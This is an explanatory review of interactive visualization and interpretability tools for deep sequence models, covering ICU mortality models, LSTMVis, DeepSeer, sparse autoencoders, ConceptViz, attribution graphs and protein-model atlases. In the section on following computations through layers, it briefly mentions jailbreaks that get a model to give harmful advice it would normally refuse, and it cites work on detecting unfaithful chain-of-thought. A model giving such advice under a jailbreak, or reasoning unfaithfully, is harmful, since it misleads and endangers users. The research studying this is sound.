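# Interactive visual tools for explaining deep sequence models to domain experts

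## Sequence models, explanations and interactive visual tools

A sequence model is a program that learns from past examples to predict something from ordered data, such as the readings in a hospital chart, the entries in a machine's fault log or the words of a text. Deep sequence models are neural networks, which are layers of arithmetic with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell why a model made a prediction by reading those numbers. Interactive visual tools try to help by turning a model's inputs, outputs and inner workings into charts that domain experts, such as clinicians or mechanics, can explore without knowing how to build a network. Designers of these tools disagree about what the charts should show. To follow the disagreement, a newcomer needs to know a little about the data, the models and the different things people mean by "explanation".

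### A hospital stay as a table

*Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian et al., 2017) uses records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients, to define a prediction task that several other teams have since used. The model has to predict from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay whether the patient will die before leaving hospital.

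Each stay becomes a table with 48 rows, one per hour. Each row is an event, and its columns are features drawn from 17 clinical variables, including heart rate, blood pressure and glucose. If staff measured a variable twice within an hour, the table keeps the later value. If they did not measure it, the table repeats the previous value, or uses a preset "normal" value if there is none. A separate yes/no column shows whether the value was actually measured. Each categorical variable takes up one column per category. In total, each row has 76 numbers and each table has 3,648, plus a single label for whether the patient died or survived.

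The finished set holds 21,139 tables, and in 2,797 of them (13.23%) the patient died. Each table covers one stay, so a person admitted twice can appear twice. Harutyunyan and colleagues also dropped every stay shorter than 48 hours, so patients who died in the unit during the first two days are missing. Choices like these affect any chart drawn from the data, where a glucose line that stays flat for six hours may be one blood test result copied five times.

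Logistic regression, a simpler method, cannot process such a table row by row, so Harutyunyan and colleagues first reduced each table to 714 summary statistics (six, such as the minimum and the mean, for each variable over seven stretches of the stay) and then fitted a weighted sum of them. Recurrent networks, which do process the table row by row, outperformed logistic regression on all four of the team's prediction tasks, though on mortality the difference was statistically significant for only three of the six versions the team tried.

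### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network works through the table from the top and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each row to the next. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the basic update, which in slightly simplified notation is

hₜ = σ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

Here xₜ is the row for hour t, and hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state from the hour before. W and U are grids of weights and b is a list of offsets, all set during training. The function σ applies a curve to each result; without it, the whole network would reduce to one weighted sum. The hidden state starts at zero. The network combines it with hour 1 to get h₁, then combines h₁ with hour 2 to get h₂, and continues through hour 48 using the same W, U and b. The prediction uses only the last hidden state, h₄₈. The baseline network in *Using Clinical Notes with Time Series Data for ICU Management* (2019) takes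 a weighted sum of the numbers in h₄₈ and converts it to a value between 0 and 1, which is the predicted risk of death. Training compares such predictions with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

The weakness of this scheme is that early hours fade. Whatever hour 3 contributed must survive 45 further updates to reach h₄₈, and the effect of a change at hour 3 is a product of 45 factors, which tends either to vanish or to explode. Hanada puts the working memory of a plain recurrent network at ten steps or so. The usual remedy is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which keeps a second list of numbers, the cell state c, and controls it with gates whose values lie between 0 and 1:

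cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The forget gate f sets how much of each old entry to keep, the input gate i how much of the new candidate g to add, and the output gate o how much to pass on to the hidden state. The network recomputes all three gates each hour from the new row and the previous hidden state. An entry whose forget gate stays at 0.99 still holds about 62% of its hour-1 content at hour 48, while at 0.9 it holds less than 1%. A well-trained LSTM can preserve information over several hundred steps.

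The hidden state is still not legible to a doctor. Each entry mixes all 76 features over all the hours so far, so no entry stands for heart rate or glucose, and a doctor looking at h₄₈ would see only a column of unlabeled numbers.

### Attention and transformers

An attention mechanism lets a model use earlier hours directly when it makes a prediction. The model computes a score for every hour, raises *e* to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total to get weights that add up to one. Three hours with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then multiplies each hour's hidden state by its weight and predicts from the sum. Each hour has a single weight, which is easy to draw as a bar, and many tools do so. Researchers dispute whether these weights measure how important each hour is to the prediction.

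One difficulty is visible from the construction. The weight for hour 30 applies to the hidden state at hour 30, which already contains traces of hours 1 to 29. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, rearranged the network to avoid this. Their model treats a patient's record as a series of visits and turns the medical codes of each visit into a vector without mixing in any other visit. The recurrent part serves only to produce the attention weights, one for the visit as a whole and a further set for the components of its vector. The prediction comes from the weighted sum of the visits, so that with the weights held fixed it splits exactly into a contribution from each code in each visit. (In practice a different code would also change the weights.)

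*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) removed recurrence entirely. Its model, the transformer, computes a query, a key and a value vector from each row. To update hour 40, the model multiplies that hour's query with every hour's key, turns the scores into weights as above, and takes the weighted sum of the values. It does this for all hours at once. Information from hour 1 can therefore reach hour 48 in one step, whereas a recurrent network needs 47. Because the comparisons don't depend on order, the model adds a vector encoding position to each row. It also runs several sets of comparisons in parallel, called heads, and stacks the whole operation in layers. The computation needed for the comparisons grows with the square of the number of rows.

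There are now far more weights to draw. Each head has a grid of 48 by 48, or 2,304 weights. The part of the original transformer that takes in the input had six layers with eight heads each, so a single stay would produce 110,592 attention weights, and there is no obvious way to reduce them to one bar per hour.

Both recurrent networks and transformers are in use. *TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid* (2026) is a recurrent network with attention that predicts deaths in intensive care. In *MIMIC-Sepsis* (2025), a benchmark of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a transformer predicted mortality better than an LSTM and a linear model. The large medical-record models listed in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) include a transformer trained on the histories of 1.6 million patients and another trained on 55 million patient records. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with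 Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) reports that AUROC scores on the MIMIC-III mortality task typically fall between 0.87 and 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing would score 0.5.

### What counts as an explanation

A good AUROC shows that the model ranks patients well, but not why it ranks a particular patient high. The most common kind of explanation is feature attribution, which scores each input feature for its part in a prediction. Choo and Liu (2018) note in *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning* that machine-learning researchers typically mean feature attribution when they speak of interpreting a model. One intensive-care stay could have up to 3,648 such scores.

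A tool can calculate the contribution score it displays for a reading in several ways, which may give different results. One is to change the input. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.40, and it drops to 0.31 when an analyst replaces the blood pressure at hour 40 with a normal value. That reading then gets a score of 0.09, although a different choice of "normal" value would have given a different score. Another way is to compute the gradient, which is how steeply the risk rises or falls when the reading changes slightly. A third is to use the model's attention weights.

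Besides attribution, La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues (2023), in *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*, describe explanations that show similar past cases, and counterfactuals, which look for the smallest edit that would change the prediction. They separate local explanations, which concern one input, from global ones, which describe the model's behaviour over many inputs or a whole dataset. They also distinguish post-hoc explanations, computed from outside for a model that was not designed to supply them, from those built into a model's architecture. Models with built-in explanations include RETAIN and models that compare each new input with prototypes, which are stored examples or parts of examples. La Rosa and colleagues add that even these models do not fully explain how they reach a prediction.

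Any explanation can be judged on its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model computes, and its plausibility, which is how reasonable it looks to a person. The yes/no columns in the intensive-care table show how an explanation can have one without the other. Suppose staff test glucose more often in patients who worry them. A network could learn to predict a higher risk for anyone with frequent tests, whatever the results. A chart that attributed the risk to high glucose would then look sensible to a doctor but misdescribe the model. If the chart highlighted the yes/no columns instead, it would be faithful, but the doctor might well take it for a bug.

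*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) cites Lipton's observation that an explanation can accompany a prediction without revealing the mechanism behind it. It also cites Miller's argument that explanations meant for people should have a structure that people accept. Someone who followed only Miller's advice could produce charts that users accept but that misrepresent how the model works.

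### What makes a tool visual analytics

Visual analytics combines automated analysis with interactive charts to help people reason and make decisions about large, complex data, according to a definition by Keim and colleagues that La Rosa and colleagues adopt. By this definition, a printed heatmap of contribution scores is a visualisation but not visual analytics. La Rosa and colleagues' survey covered 67 systems and left out static pictures.

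In the running example, a doctor might begin with a projection, a map on which each of the 21,139 stays is a dot and similar stays lie close together. When she circles a group of dots, the linked charts beside the map redraw to show only those patients' ages and outcomes. She then keeps only the hours with the highest contribution scores, and finally opens a single stay to look at it hour by hour. *Interactive Visualization for Explaining Value-level Feature Attribution in Event Prediction with RNNs* (Wang, Wang and Ma, 2020) describes ViSFA, a system that supports this kind of circling and filtering.

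So far she has changed only what is on the screen. With a what-if edit, she could change the input instead, for example by lowering the blood pressure at hour 40, and the model would run again and predict a new risk. This tests how the model responds to a new input, whereas filtering only rearranges existing results. La Rosa and colleagues wanted more tools to offer what-if edits. Steering alters the model itself in response to a user's corrections. Choo and Liu count it among the field's three aims, along with understanding and debugging models.

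### Who the tools are for

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) identifies three user roles, based on conversations with research groups in language processing and computational biology. Architects design new networks. An architect working on the mortality model would want to know what the entries of the hidden state respond to, and whether another design would capture more. Trainers apply a known design to a problem in their own field. They understand the basics of training and need to know whether it worked and whether the network relies on some quirk of the data, such as those testing columns. End users apply a finished model to new data, and mostly want to explain its results and find out what happened when something goes wrong.

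Strobelt and colleagues give data scientists and product engineers as examples of end users, but their expertise is very different from that of a doctor on a ward. Such a doctor may never have heard of a hidden state. She needs to know whether a prediction of high risk rests on something clinically real, whether the model treats similar patients alike, and when to disregard its predictions. ViSFA's designers intended it for analysts with no knowledge of machine learning. In 2023, La Rosa and colleagues were still calling for more research on tools for end users.

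There are four main views on how to explain deep sequence models to domain experts. Strobelt and colleagues look for patterns in the hidden states of a trained model, without changing the model. Wang and colleagues object that explanations of single predictions easily miss broader patterns, and would summarise whole classes, for example by comparing all the patients who died with all who survived. Choi and colleagues would build the explanation into the model, so that the displayed contributions are terms in the sum that produces the prediction. The most sceptical view is that nobody should trust any display until it has passed tests that do not depend on its designers' own examples. This view extends the call by Hohman and colleagues for better studies of whether these tools are usable and useful.

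## The case for inspecting a trained model's internals

The recurrent mortality model predicts from its last hidden state, h₄₈, alone, so if it picked up on how often staff tested glucose, h₄₈ must contain some trace of the testing. The case for inspecting internals rests on this fact. Adding attention would also give an analyst something to inspect, but it means changing the network, which Strobelt and colleagues wanted to avoid. LIME, a popular tool, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour on similar inputs. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) argue in *DeepSeer* that this explanation may fit the network poorly because LIME ignores the network's intermediate states.

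Nobody knows in advance what a network's states represent, so a designer cannot settle on a fixed list of things to plot. An analyst has to guess what a pattern means, check the guess against more examples, and then keep, change or drop it. An interactive tool makes each round quick.

The argument has a gap, because a state can hold information that the output never uses. For example, h₄₈ might preserve a patient's temperature from the first morning even though that temperature has no effect on the predicted risk. No plot of h₄₈ would reveal this, so an analyst has to change the state and rerun the rest of the model to find out. LSTMVis and DeepSeer do not offer this, but some later tools do.

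### Searching by hidden state: LSTMVis

LSTMVis, which Strobelt and colleagues put online in 2016, lays a text out along the horizontal axis and plots the value of each hidden-state unit as a line across it. An early prototype used a heatmap, the usual choice at the time. Strobelt and colleagues dropped it because people judge position better than colour, and because a heatmap emphasises neighbouring rows even though the order of the units is arbitrary.

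A network with 300 units produces a tangle of 300 lines, and the user cuts it down by selecting words. In one example she drags across "a little prince" and sets a threshold. LSTMVis keeps every unit whose value reaches the threshold at all three words. Suppose the network had only four units, with these invented values:

| Unit | of | a | little | prince | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
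| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A threshold of 0.3 keeps units 1, 2 and 4. Unit 3 drops out because it dips at "little". Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes unit 2. The user can also require a unit to be "off" just before the phrase, which removes unit 4 because it was already high at "of". This leaves unit 1, which switches on with the phrase and off after it.

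The tool then searches the rest of the data, often more than a million words, for other stretches of text with the same units on. It ranks them by how many units in the user's set stay above the threshold throughout, and breaks ties in favour of stretches where fewer other units do. The 50 best matches appear one per row, and the user can colour their words by part of speech or any other annotation she has loaded. She then looks for what the matches have in common.

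Strobelt and colleagues first tried this where they knew the answer. They trained a network on an artificial language of nested parentheses, up to four deep, in which each digit is the current depth. Selecting an opening parenthesis followed by a 4 picked out several units, and the matches were other stretches at depth four, of varying lengths. They then used a 650-unit network that predicted the next word in *Wall Street Journal* text and had been given no information about grammar. Selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only other noun phrases, most of which shared no opening words with it. Selecting a phrase that began "has invited" returned verb phrases.

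The search in LSTMVis returns only the closest matches, so it can show that the top 50 are all noun phrases, but not how many other noun phrases fail to activate the same units. Strobelt and colleagues say that the tool can only supply clues. To follow up on the noun-phrase clue, they worked outside LSTMVis and computed the set of active units for every noun and verb phrase in an annotated collection. They then plotted the sets on a projection, where the noun phrases separated from the verb phrases.

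They also found that a single unit seldom means anything on its own in text or biological data, apart from a few that track quotation marks, brackets and commas. (Pop songs were an exception. In a network trained on 219,000 chords, single units switched on at the start of a standard progression and off when it resolved.)

One LSTMVis user was a genomics researcher who had trained a network to predict where proteins bind to DNA. He noticed with the tool that one layer used very few of its units and that another showed artefacts from a badly aligned component, and he changed his later experiments accordingly. A biologist who had only received the finished predictions could hardly have made these discoveries. Strobelt and colleagues designed the tool for people who design and train models, and left end users for later. Only about 10% of visitors to their website tried the online demonstration,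 and most of those stayed with the datasets shown in the introductory video.

### Turning hidden states into a diagram: DeepSeer

Strobelt and colleagues admit that a plot of more than 500 units is hard to analyse as a whole. They tried overviews, including projections of the hidden states, but these revealed little on large datasets. Wang, Huang and colleagues thought the problem was showing raw numbers at all, so their tool, DeepSeer, groups similar hidden states and shows the words that go with each group.

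DeepSeer starts by running the training sentences through the network and recording the hidden state after every word. Each record is a list of 256 numbers, which principal component analysis, a standard compression method, reduces to fewer. A clustering method then sorts the records into groups, and each group becomes one abstract state. Wang, Huang and colleagues chose 40 abstract states for the two networks in their user study, to balance accuracy against the effort of reading the diagram. Each sentence becomes a path through these states. For example, the network might be in state 13 after the first word and in state 9 after the second and third. DeepSeer draws the states as circles and the moves between them as arrows. A circle's colour shows which prediction usually goes with that state, and clicking on the circle brings up the state's most frequent words and phrases.

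The diagram is a simplified version of the network it is meant to explain. Wang, Huang and colleagues compared the two on three tasks and found that they made the same prediction for 99%, 97% and 85% of test texts.

In a debugging example for DeepSeer, an imaginary developer, Alice, examines a network that sorts online comments into negative (abusive) and positive. She looks at an abusive comment that the network has marked positive. DeepSeer feeds the hidden state after each word into the network's output layer, as if the comment had ended there, so Alice can follow the prediction word by word. It turns negative at an insult containing "ugly head" and positive again at "quarters". Alice searches the training data for "quarters" and finds it in 27 positive comments and one negative. She concludes that the network has learned a false association, and plans to collect more comments containing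 the word and to try an architecture with a longer memory.

The path through the states locates the error well, but the diagnosis is weaker than it looks. Of the 100,000 training comments, 92,062 were positive. A random sample of 28 would contain about two negative comments on average, and about a third of such samples would contain one or none. So "quarters" may be no more tied to positive comments than most other words, and the general shortage of abusive examples, which Alice also notices, could also explain the mistake. The story ends before she retrains the network. In a 28-person study, programmers who used DeepSeer diagnosed more errors correctly than those who used LIME, but this example shows how easily someone who sees clearly where a prediction changed can move on to a theory of why.

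### Sparse autoencoders

Neither tool transfers easily to large language models, which are transformers. Transformers process all the words of a text at once, so DeepSeer has no single path from word to word to draw. Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest following the states from layer to layer instead. The states are also much bigger. Google's Gemma 2 9B, a language model that researchers often study, has 3,584 numbers per token (a word or part of a word) at each layer. Most of those numbers mean nothing individually. A network can represent more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units, which researchers call superposition. One unit might then respond to both ducks and the colour yellow.

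A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to pull such mixtures apart. Its input is the list of numbers x from one layer of the language model, and it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The list f is much longer than x. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, use an autoencoder that turns Gemma's 3,584 numbers into 16,384. Each entry of f is a feature (a learned pattern, unlike the input features of a hospital table). Training pushes in two directions at once. The reconstruction x̂ should be as close to x as possible, and nearly all of f should be zero. Typically fewer than 1% of the features are active for any one token. The autoencoder therefore has to rebuild each x from a few reusable parts, and the hope is that each part will correspond to one concept. Some versions enforce sparsity directly,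 by keeping the largest entries, perhaps 64 of them, and setting the rest to zero.

This procedure doesn't name the features, so a researcher has to read the passages that activate each one most strongly and guess what they share. Kim and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which seems to represent mathematics, and another that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which seems to represent spelling mistakes.

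Inspecting a model's internals gives less direct evidence when it relies on a sparse autoencoder. LSTMVis plotted values that the network itself had computed. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the model's internal values, and the features it produces reproduce those values only approximately. A feature that looks odd may therefore reflect something odd in the language model or a flaw in the autoencoder.

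### From a concept to a feature: ConceptViz

In *ConceptViz*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built a tool for checking whether a language model has a feature for a given concept. They used Gemma 2 2B, a smaller relative of the model above. It has 26 layers, each with an autoencoder of 16,384 features, for a total of about 426,000. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, had already written a short description of each feature.

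In the main ConceptViz example, a user types "plant". ConceptViz suggests a more specific query about plants, cultivation and agriculture, then converts the query and all the feature descriptions into vectors to measure how similar they are in meaning. It ranks the model's 26 layers by how many of the best-matching features each contains, and the user picks layer 4. That layer's features appear on a projection, with the good matches highlighted in colour, though any projection introduces some distortion. The user finds feature 983, whose description mentions plants and plant-related topics, near a cluster of environmental topics.

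So far she has only searched through descriptions. The next view compares the description with what the feature does. It takes a sample of passages and plots how strongly each activates the feature against how well it matches the description. If the description is good, the dots lie near the diagonal. One dot off the diagonal represents a passage that activates the feature strongly but has little to do with vegetation, because it uses "plant" to mean a factory. The feature evidently responds to the word itself as well as to the botanical idea, and the description missed this.

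The user then tests the feature in two ways. First, she types her own sentences and sees which words activate it. Then she steers the model by adding a multiple of the feature's column in W_dec to the layer's activations while the model is writing. Given the start of a sentence about a beautiful garden, the model wrote more about plants when she raised the feature, and the text shifted towards feelings and the surroundings when she suppressed it. This kind of test provides what LSTMVis lacked, since it changes the state and observes the output, although a single prompt is weak evidence.

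Checking what features respond to can also distinguish ones that look alike. Feature 6610 responded strongly to the names of superheroes, and so did its neighbour, 9638. But 9638 also responded to Harry Potter and not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the monkey king of Chinese legend, so the user took it to be about entertainment franchises.

Twelve computer-science students who tried ConceptViz rated every part of it above 4 out of 5. All of them already knew something about sparse autoencoders, so their ratings are weak evidence of how well a botanist could use it. ConceptViz also finds features through their descriptions, so it can miss a feature that is badly described, and user ratings would not reveal this. If GPT-4o-mini had described feature 983 as being about buildings, a search for "plant" would probably never have found it, and the user would have had no reason to run the tests that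 expose a bad description.

### Following a computation through the layers

Other tools dispense with autoencoders and translate the model's states directly into words. A language model already has a component that turns its final state into a probability for each possible next token. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, apply the same kind of decoding to every layer. In many models the early layers resemble the input, where tokens become vectors, and the late ones the output, where vectors become tokens. InTraVisTo therefore blends the two conversion tables. At layer l of L it uses

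W(l) = (1 − l/L) W_in + (l/L) W_out

The result is a grid with a column for each position in the text and a row for each layer. Each cell shows the most likely token, and a darker cell means a higher probability.

Brunello and colleagues examined a mistake by Mistral 7B, an open language model. They asked it to reverse the number 13843234, and it answered 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and the 3. In the column for the first wrong digit, the 3 became probable about one layer later than the correct digits did in their columns, and the prediction stayed less certain. They then looked at what each component had added at each layer. Around layer 29 of 32, a feed-forward block (the part of a layer that works on one position at a time) had produced the correct 8, but too weakly to displace the 3.

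To test whether a lost 8 caused the mistake, they replaced the 3 in the model's internal state with an 8 and let the model continue. It wrote 432348313. The swapped digits were now right, but there was an extra 3 at the end, perhaps because a state edited by hand differs from one the network would have produced. The test shows that the state at that point affects the output, but it cannot show that a lost 8 caused the original mistake, since inserting an 8 would push the model towards writing 8 whatever had gone wrong. The supporting measurement is also weak evidence. InTraVisTo estimates that the block with the 8 contributed 1.7% of the information flow, against 1.8% or more for each of the other blocks in that layer.

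Attribution graphs trace how features affect one another across layers. Anthropic introduced the technique as circuit tracing. According to *WASD* (2026), researchers first build a replacement model that approximates parts of the original with components that are easier to interpret. They then run one prompt and draw the result as a network. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) lists three kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each layer and position, and the candidates for the next token. Weighted arrows show how much one node contributes to another. In principle, a reader can follow the arrows back from the answer.

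In practice the graphs are very large. For a model that handles both images and text, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) allowed up to 7,500 feature nodes in one graph, and a simple question about a picture took 20 minutes on a high-end processor. Someone then has to sort the features into meaningful groups, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain in *ADAG* that all earlier work relied on ad hoc human judgement for this. They automated the grouping and the descriptions, and found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give harmful advice it would normally refuse.

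Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give the feature descriptions to a language model and ask it to group them. They tested this on questions with an unstated middle step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which requires identifying Texas first. Their method found a group for the middle step in 97 of 100 prompts. They then annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text and had a language model pick out the interesting ones for people to look at.

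### When language models write the descriptions

That last step reflects the main objection to this approach, that people can't read so many features. A typical autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144 of them, and Kim and colleagues report that earlier studies often checked about a hundred by hand. The researchers in their study needed at least 45 seconds to judge whether a description fitted a feature. At that pace, checking one layer of Gemma would take more than 200 hours.

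SAEfarer, a tool presented in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), helps users choose which features to inspect by letting them rank features by how often a text classifier is wrong when each feature is active. A developer can start with the features associated with errors, regardless of how those features are described. Five doctoral students in interpretability and related fields have tried the tool.

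The more common response is to use language models to interpret the features. One model, the explainer, receives passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. Another, the scorer, receives the description and new passages, and predicts which of those passages will activate the feature. The description passes if the predictions are accurate.

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, did this for a search system that retrieves medical literature. With a small medical language model as both explainer and scorer, the predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the truth on the collection that supplied the descriptions, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On five other medical collections, the correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.33. Five clinicians then did the scorer's job on 30 passages, and their pooled answers were right for 27. This is a good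 result, but Bouchacourt and Brison had drawn the features from the 60 with the highest automated scores, out of as many as 3,072. The clinicians' answers therefore show that the best descriptions make sense to doctors, but the test didn't cover ordinary ones.

The procedure is also circular, since language models both write the descriptions and grade them. Kim and colleagues built DECODE to put people back into the loop. For each of 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, it shows 20 passages of varying activation strength, descriptions by three different language models, the points on which the three agree, and three automated scores per description. A researcher sorts the features into five categories:

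- The descriptions fit.
- They miss a pattern in the spelling or form of the words.
- They miss a pattern in the topic or tone.
- The feature is noisy, meaning that the passages have nothing in common to describe.
- Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary line.

Three interpretability researchers each used the tool for about two hours. Each assigned a final category by hand to between 85 and 106 features, and a classifier trained on their choices labelled the rest.

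By this count, the descriptions fitted 45% to 51% of the features, depending on the researcher. Nearly all the other features were noisy. If that is right, a better explainer would not help much, because those features have nothing coherent to explain. The remedy would be to retrain the autoencoder.

The share of features with good descriptions is very uncertain. Kim and colleagues compared the labels with a reference set of 233 features, using a measure that averages accuracy over the five categories and runs from 0 to 1. The labels that the researchers assigned by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65. The labels that the classifier then spread to other features, which make up almost the entire count, scored 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set is not neutral, because one of DECODE's creators compiled it with the help of another language model and it leans towards difficult cases. The finding about noise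 is more reliable because it also appears in the hand-assigned labels, where noisy features outnumbered those with a missed pattern by 16 to 5, 20 to 9 and 25 to 6.

When Kim and colleagues sorted features by automated score, with no human judgement, they identified only 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained. Researchers identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features in their sessions.

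Some failures are visible only when features are compared. Feature 13143 responds to words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and feature 13256 responds to "state". Both have accurate descriptions, and one of the researchers noticed only on seeing them side by side that the first covers every "sta" word except "state", a division that corresponds to no concept. Anybody who used feature 13143 to find words beginning with "sta" would miss one of the most common.

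One researcher read the machine-written descriptions before the passages and later reversed three decisions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stick with the first idea one meets. The two researchers who read the passages first made no such reversals. Kim and colleagues recommend that tools show the evidence before the description. ConceptViz does the opposite, because it starts with a search through descriptions.

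### Checks against biology

In biology, researchers can compare features with facts that no language model wrote. Protein language models process a protein's chain of amino acids much as other language models process text. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained autoencoders on each of the six layers of ESM-2, a small protein language model, and put the features on an interactive website. A biologist can see where a feature is active on a protein's three-dimensional structure, view similar features on a projection, and find which known biological concepts each feature matches.

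Simon and Zou compared the features an autoencoder found in ESM-2 with Swiss-Prot, a reviewed database that marks binding sites, structural motifs and other parts of proteins. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a Swiss-Prot concept well, against at most 46 of the model's own units. The scoring was lenient in one respect, because a feature got credit for a whole region if it was active on a single amino acid inside it, but the units were scored the same way. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and repeated the procedure, no feature matched a biological concept, though hundreds still matched particular types of amino acid. The matches to biological concepts must therefore come from what ESM-2 had learned, rather than from the autoencoder simply finding them in the data.

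One feature exposed an omission in the database. It was active on the Nudix box, a short sequence typical of a family of enzymes. The database labeled the Nudix box in all but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature. Another database, InterPro, recorded a Nudix motif in that protein.

Swiss-Prot concepts fit fewer than a fifth of the features, so Simon and Zou used a language model to describe the rest. Its descriptions predicted activation well on a sample of 1,200 features, with a median correlation of 0.72, although the scorer also had access to database information about each protein. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents have described all 16,384 features of a much larger protein model.

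A feature's label may look convincing but not hold up on new data. Evo 2's developers reported that their DNA model had a feature for prophages, which are viruses that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on other genomes. It marked the prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for an ordinary classifier trained on Evo 2's internal states. The score is respectable for a feature that nobody had trained to detect anything, but a biologist who had seen only the genomes where it worked well would have trusted it too much.

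A large catalogue of sensible features can also mislead people about what a model has learned. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) offers interactive atlases of two models of gene activity in single cells, with 82,525 features for one and 24,527 for the other. Many features correspond to known biology, but they mostly track the overall state of a cell. Few capture how particular genes control others, which a biologist would need to know to predict the effect of switching a gene off.

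Biologists still have few tools for explaining these models. A review, *Explainability in transformer-based models*, finds that most existing tools map attention weights and leave the needs of computational biology largely unmet. In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, researchers studied the models' internal features to learn which parts of a nanobody, a small antibody fragment, keep it stable when heated. Some features pointed to known causes, such as the chemical bonds that hold the molecule together, and others to amino acids that nobody had connected with stability. Laboratory experiments are needed to determine whether those amino acids matter. An expert had to work out manually what each feature meant, and the researchers would like interactive tools such as InterPLM to make this faster.

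## The case for summarising whole prediction classes

Suppose a university's model predicts which online students will fail. A teacher asks why it expects one of them to fail, and a feature attribution highlights a quiet week in March. She still doesn't know whether quiet weeks matter for failing students in general, how quiet a week has to be, or whether its timing matters. In *Visual Summary of Value-level Feature Attribution in Prediction Classes*, Wang, Wang and Ma (2020) object to explaining one prediction at a time for this reason. Training fits a network's weights to thousands or millions of sequences, so the network learns a pattern across a population, and any single case may show that pattern badly or not at all. Their tool, ViSFA, compares all the sequences in one class with all those in the other.

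Many models record only whether something happened, such as whether a patient received a drug. An explanation of such a model can show a company that customer visits matter, but the company wants to know how many visits it takes to keep a customer. ViSFA is also meant to show which values of a feature matter, and when.

Wang and colleagues also reason from the network's accuracy. If it has learned to separate two classes, the members of each class must have something in common that the other class lacks, and the attention weights should mark the events where it appears. This inference is sound only if different groups within a class can have different things in common. Some students fail because they never get started and others because they stop halfway. If half the failing students made ten clicks in the first month and none in the second, and the other half did the reverse, the class average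 would be five clicks in each month, a pattern no student showed. A tool that summarises a class therefore has to look for groups within it before averaging, and much of ViSFA is designed to do this.

### The 2019 heatmap

ViSFA grew out of a tool called AttributionHeatmap. Wang, Onishi and colleagues built it with analysts who wanted to know why a company's customers were leaving, and described it in *Visual Reasoning of Feature Attribution with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019). The dataset contained 31,000 monthly events from 2,584 customers, with 14 features per event, including product usage and maintenance visits. An LSTM with attention separated loyal customers from departing ones with 0.78 accuracy.

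The main display is a grid of small heatmaps, one for each pair of features. The rows and columns of a heatmap are levels of the two features, such as zero, one or two visits a month. A cell is blue if that combination is more typical of loyal customers and red if it is more typical of those who left. To see changes over time, the user opens a second chart with one vertical axis per month. Each dot on an axis is a value of the feature, and lines connect a customer's events from month to month. The user can restrict both displays to events whose attention weight, rescaled from 0 to 1, falls in a chosen range. Events outside the range disappear, and the lines skip those months.

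In the heatmaps, customers who had one unscheduled maintenance visit a month tended to stay, while those who had only scheduled visits tended to leave. This surprised people, because unscheduled maintenance means that something has broken. The proposed explanation was that when an engineer fails to solve a problem at the first visit, the follow-up counts as scheduled, so a single unscheduled visit suggests a quick repair. This is plausible, but it was proposed after the pattern was found, and a check against repair records would have been a better test. After the tool identified several maintenance features as important, the company's engineers collected more detailed data on them, and accuracy rose by 0.05.

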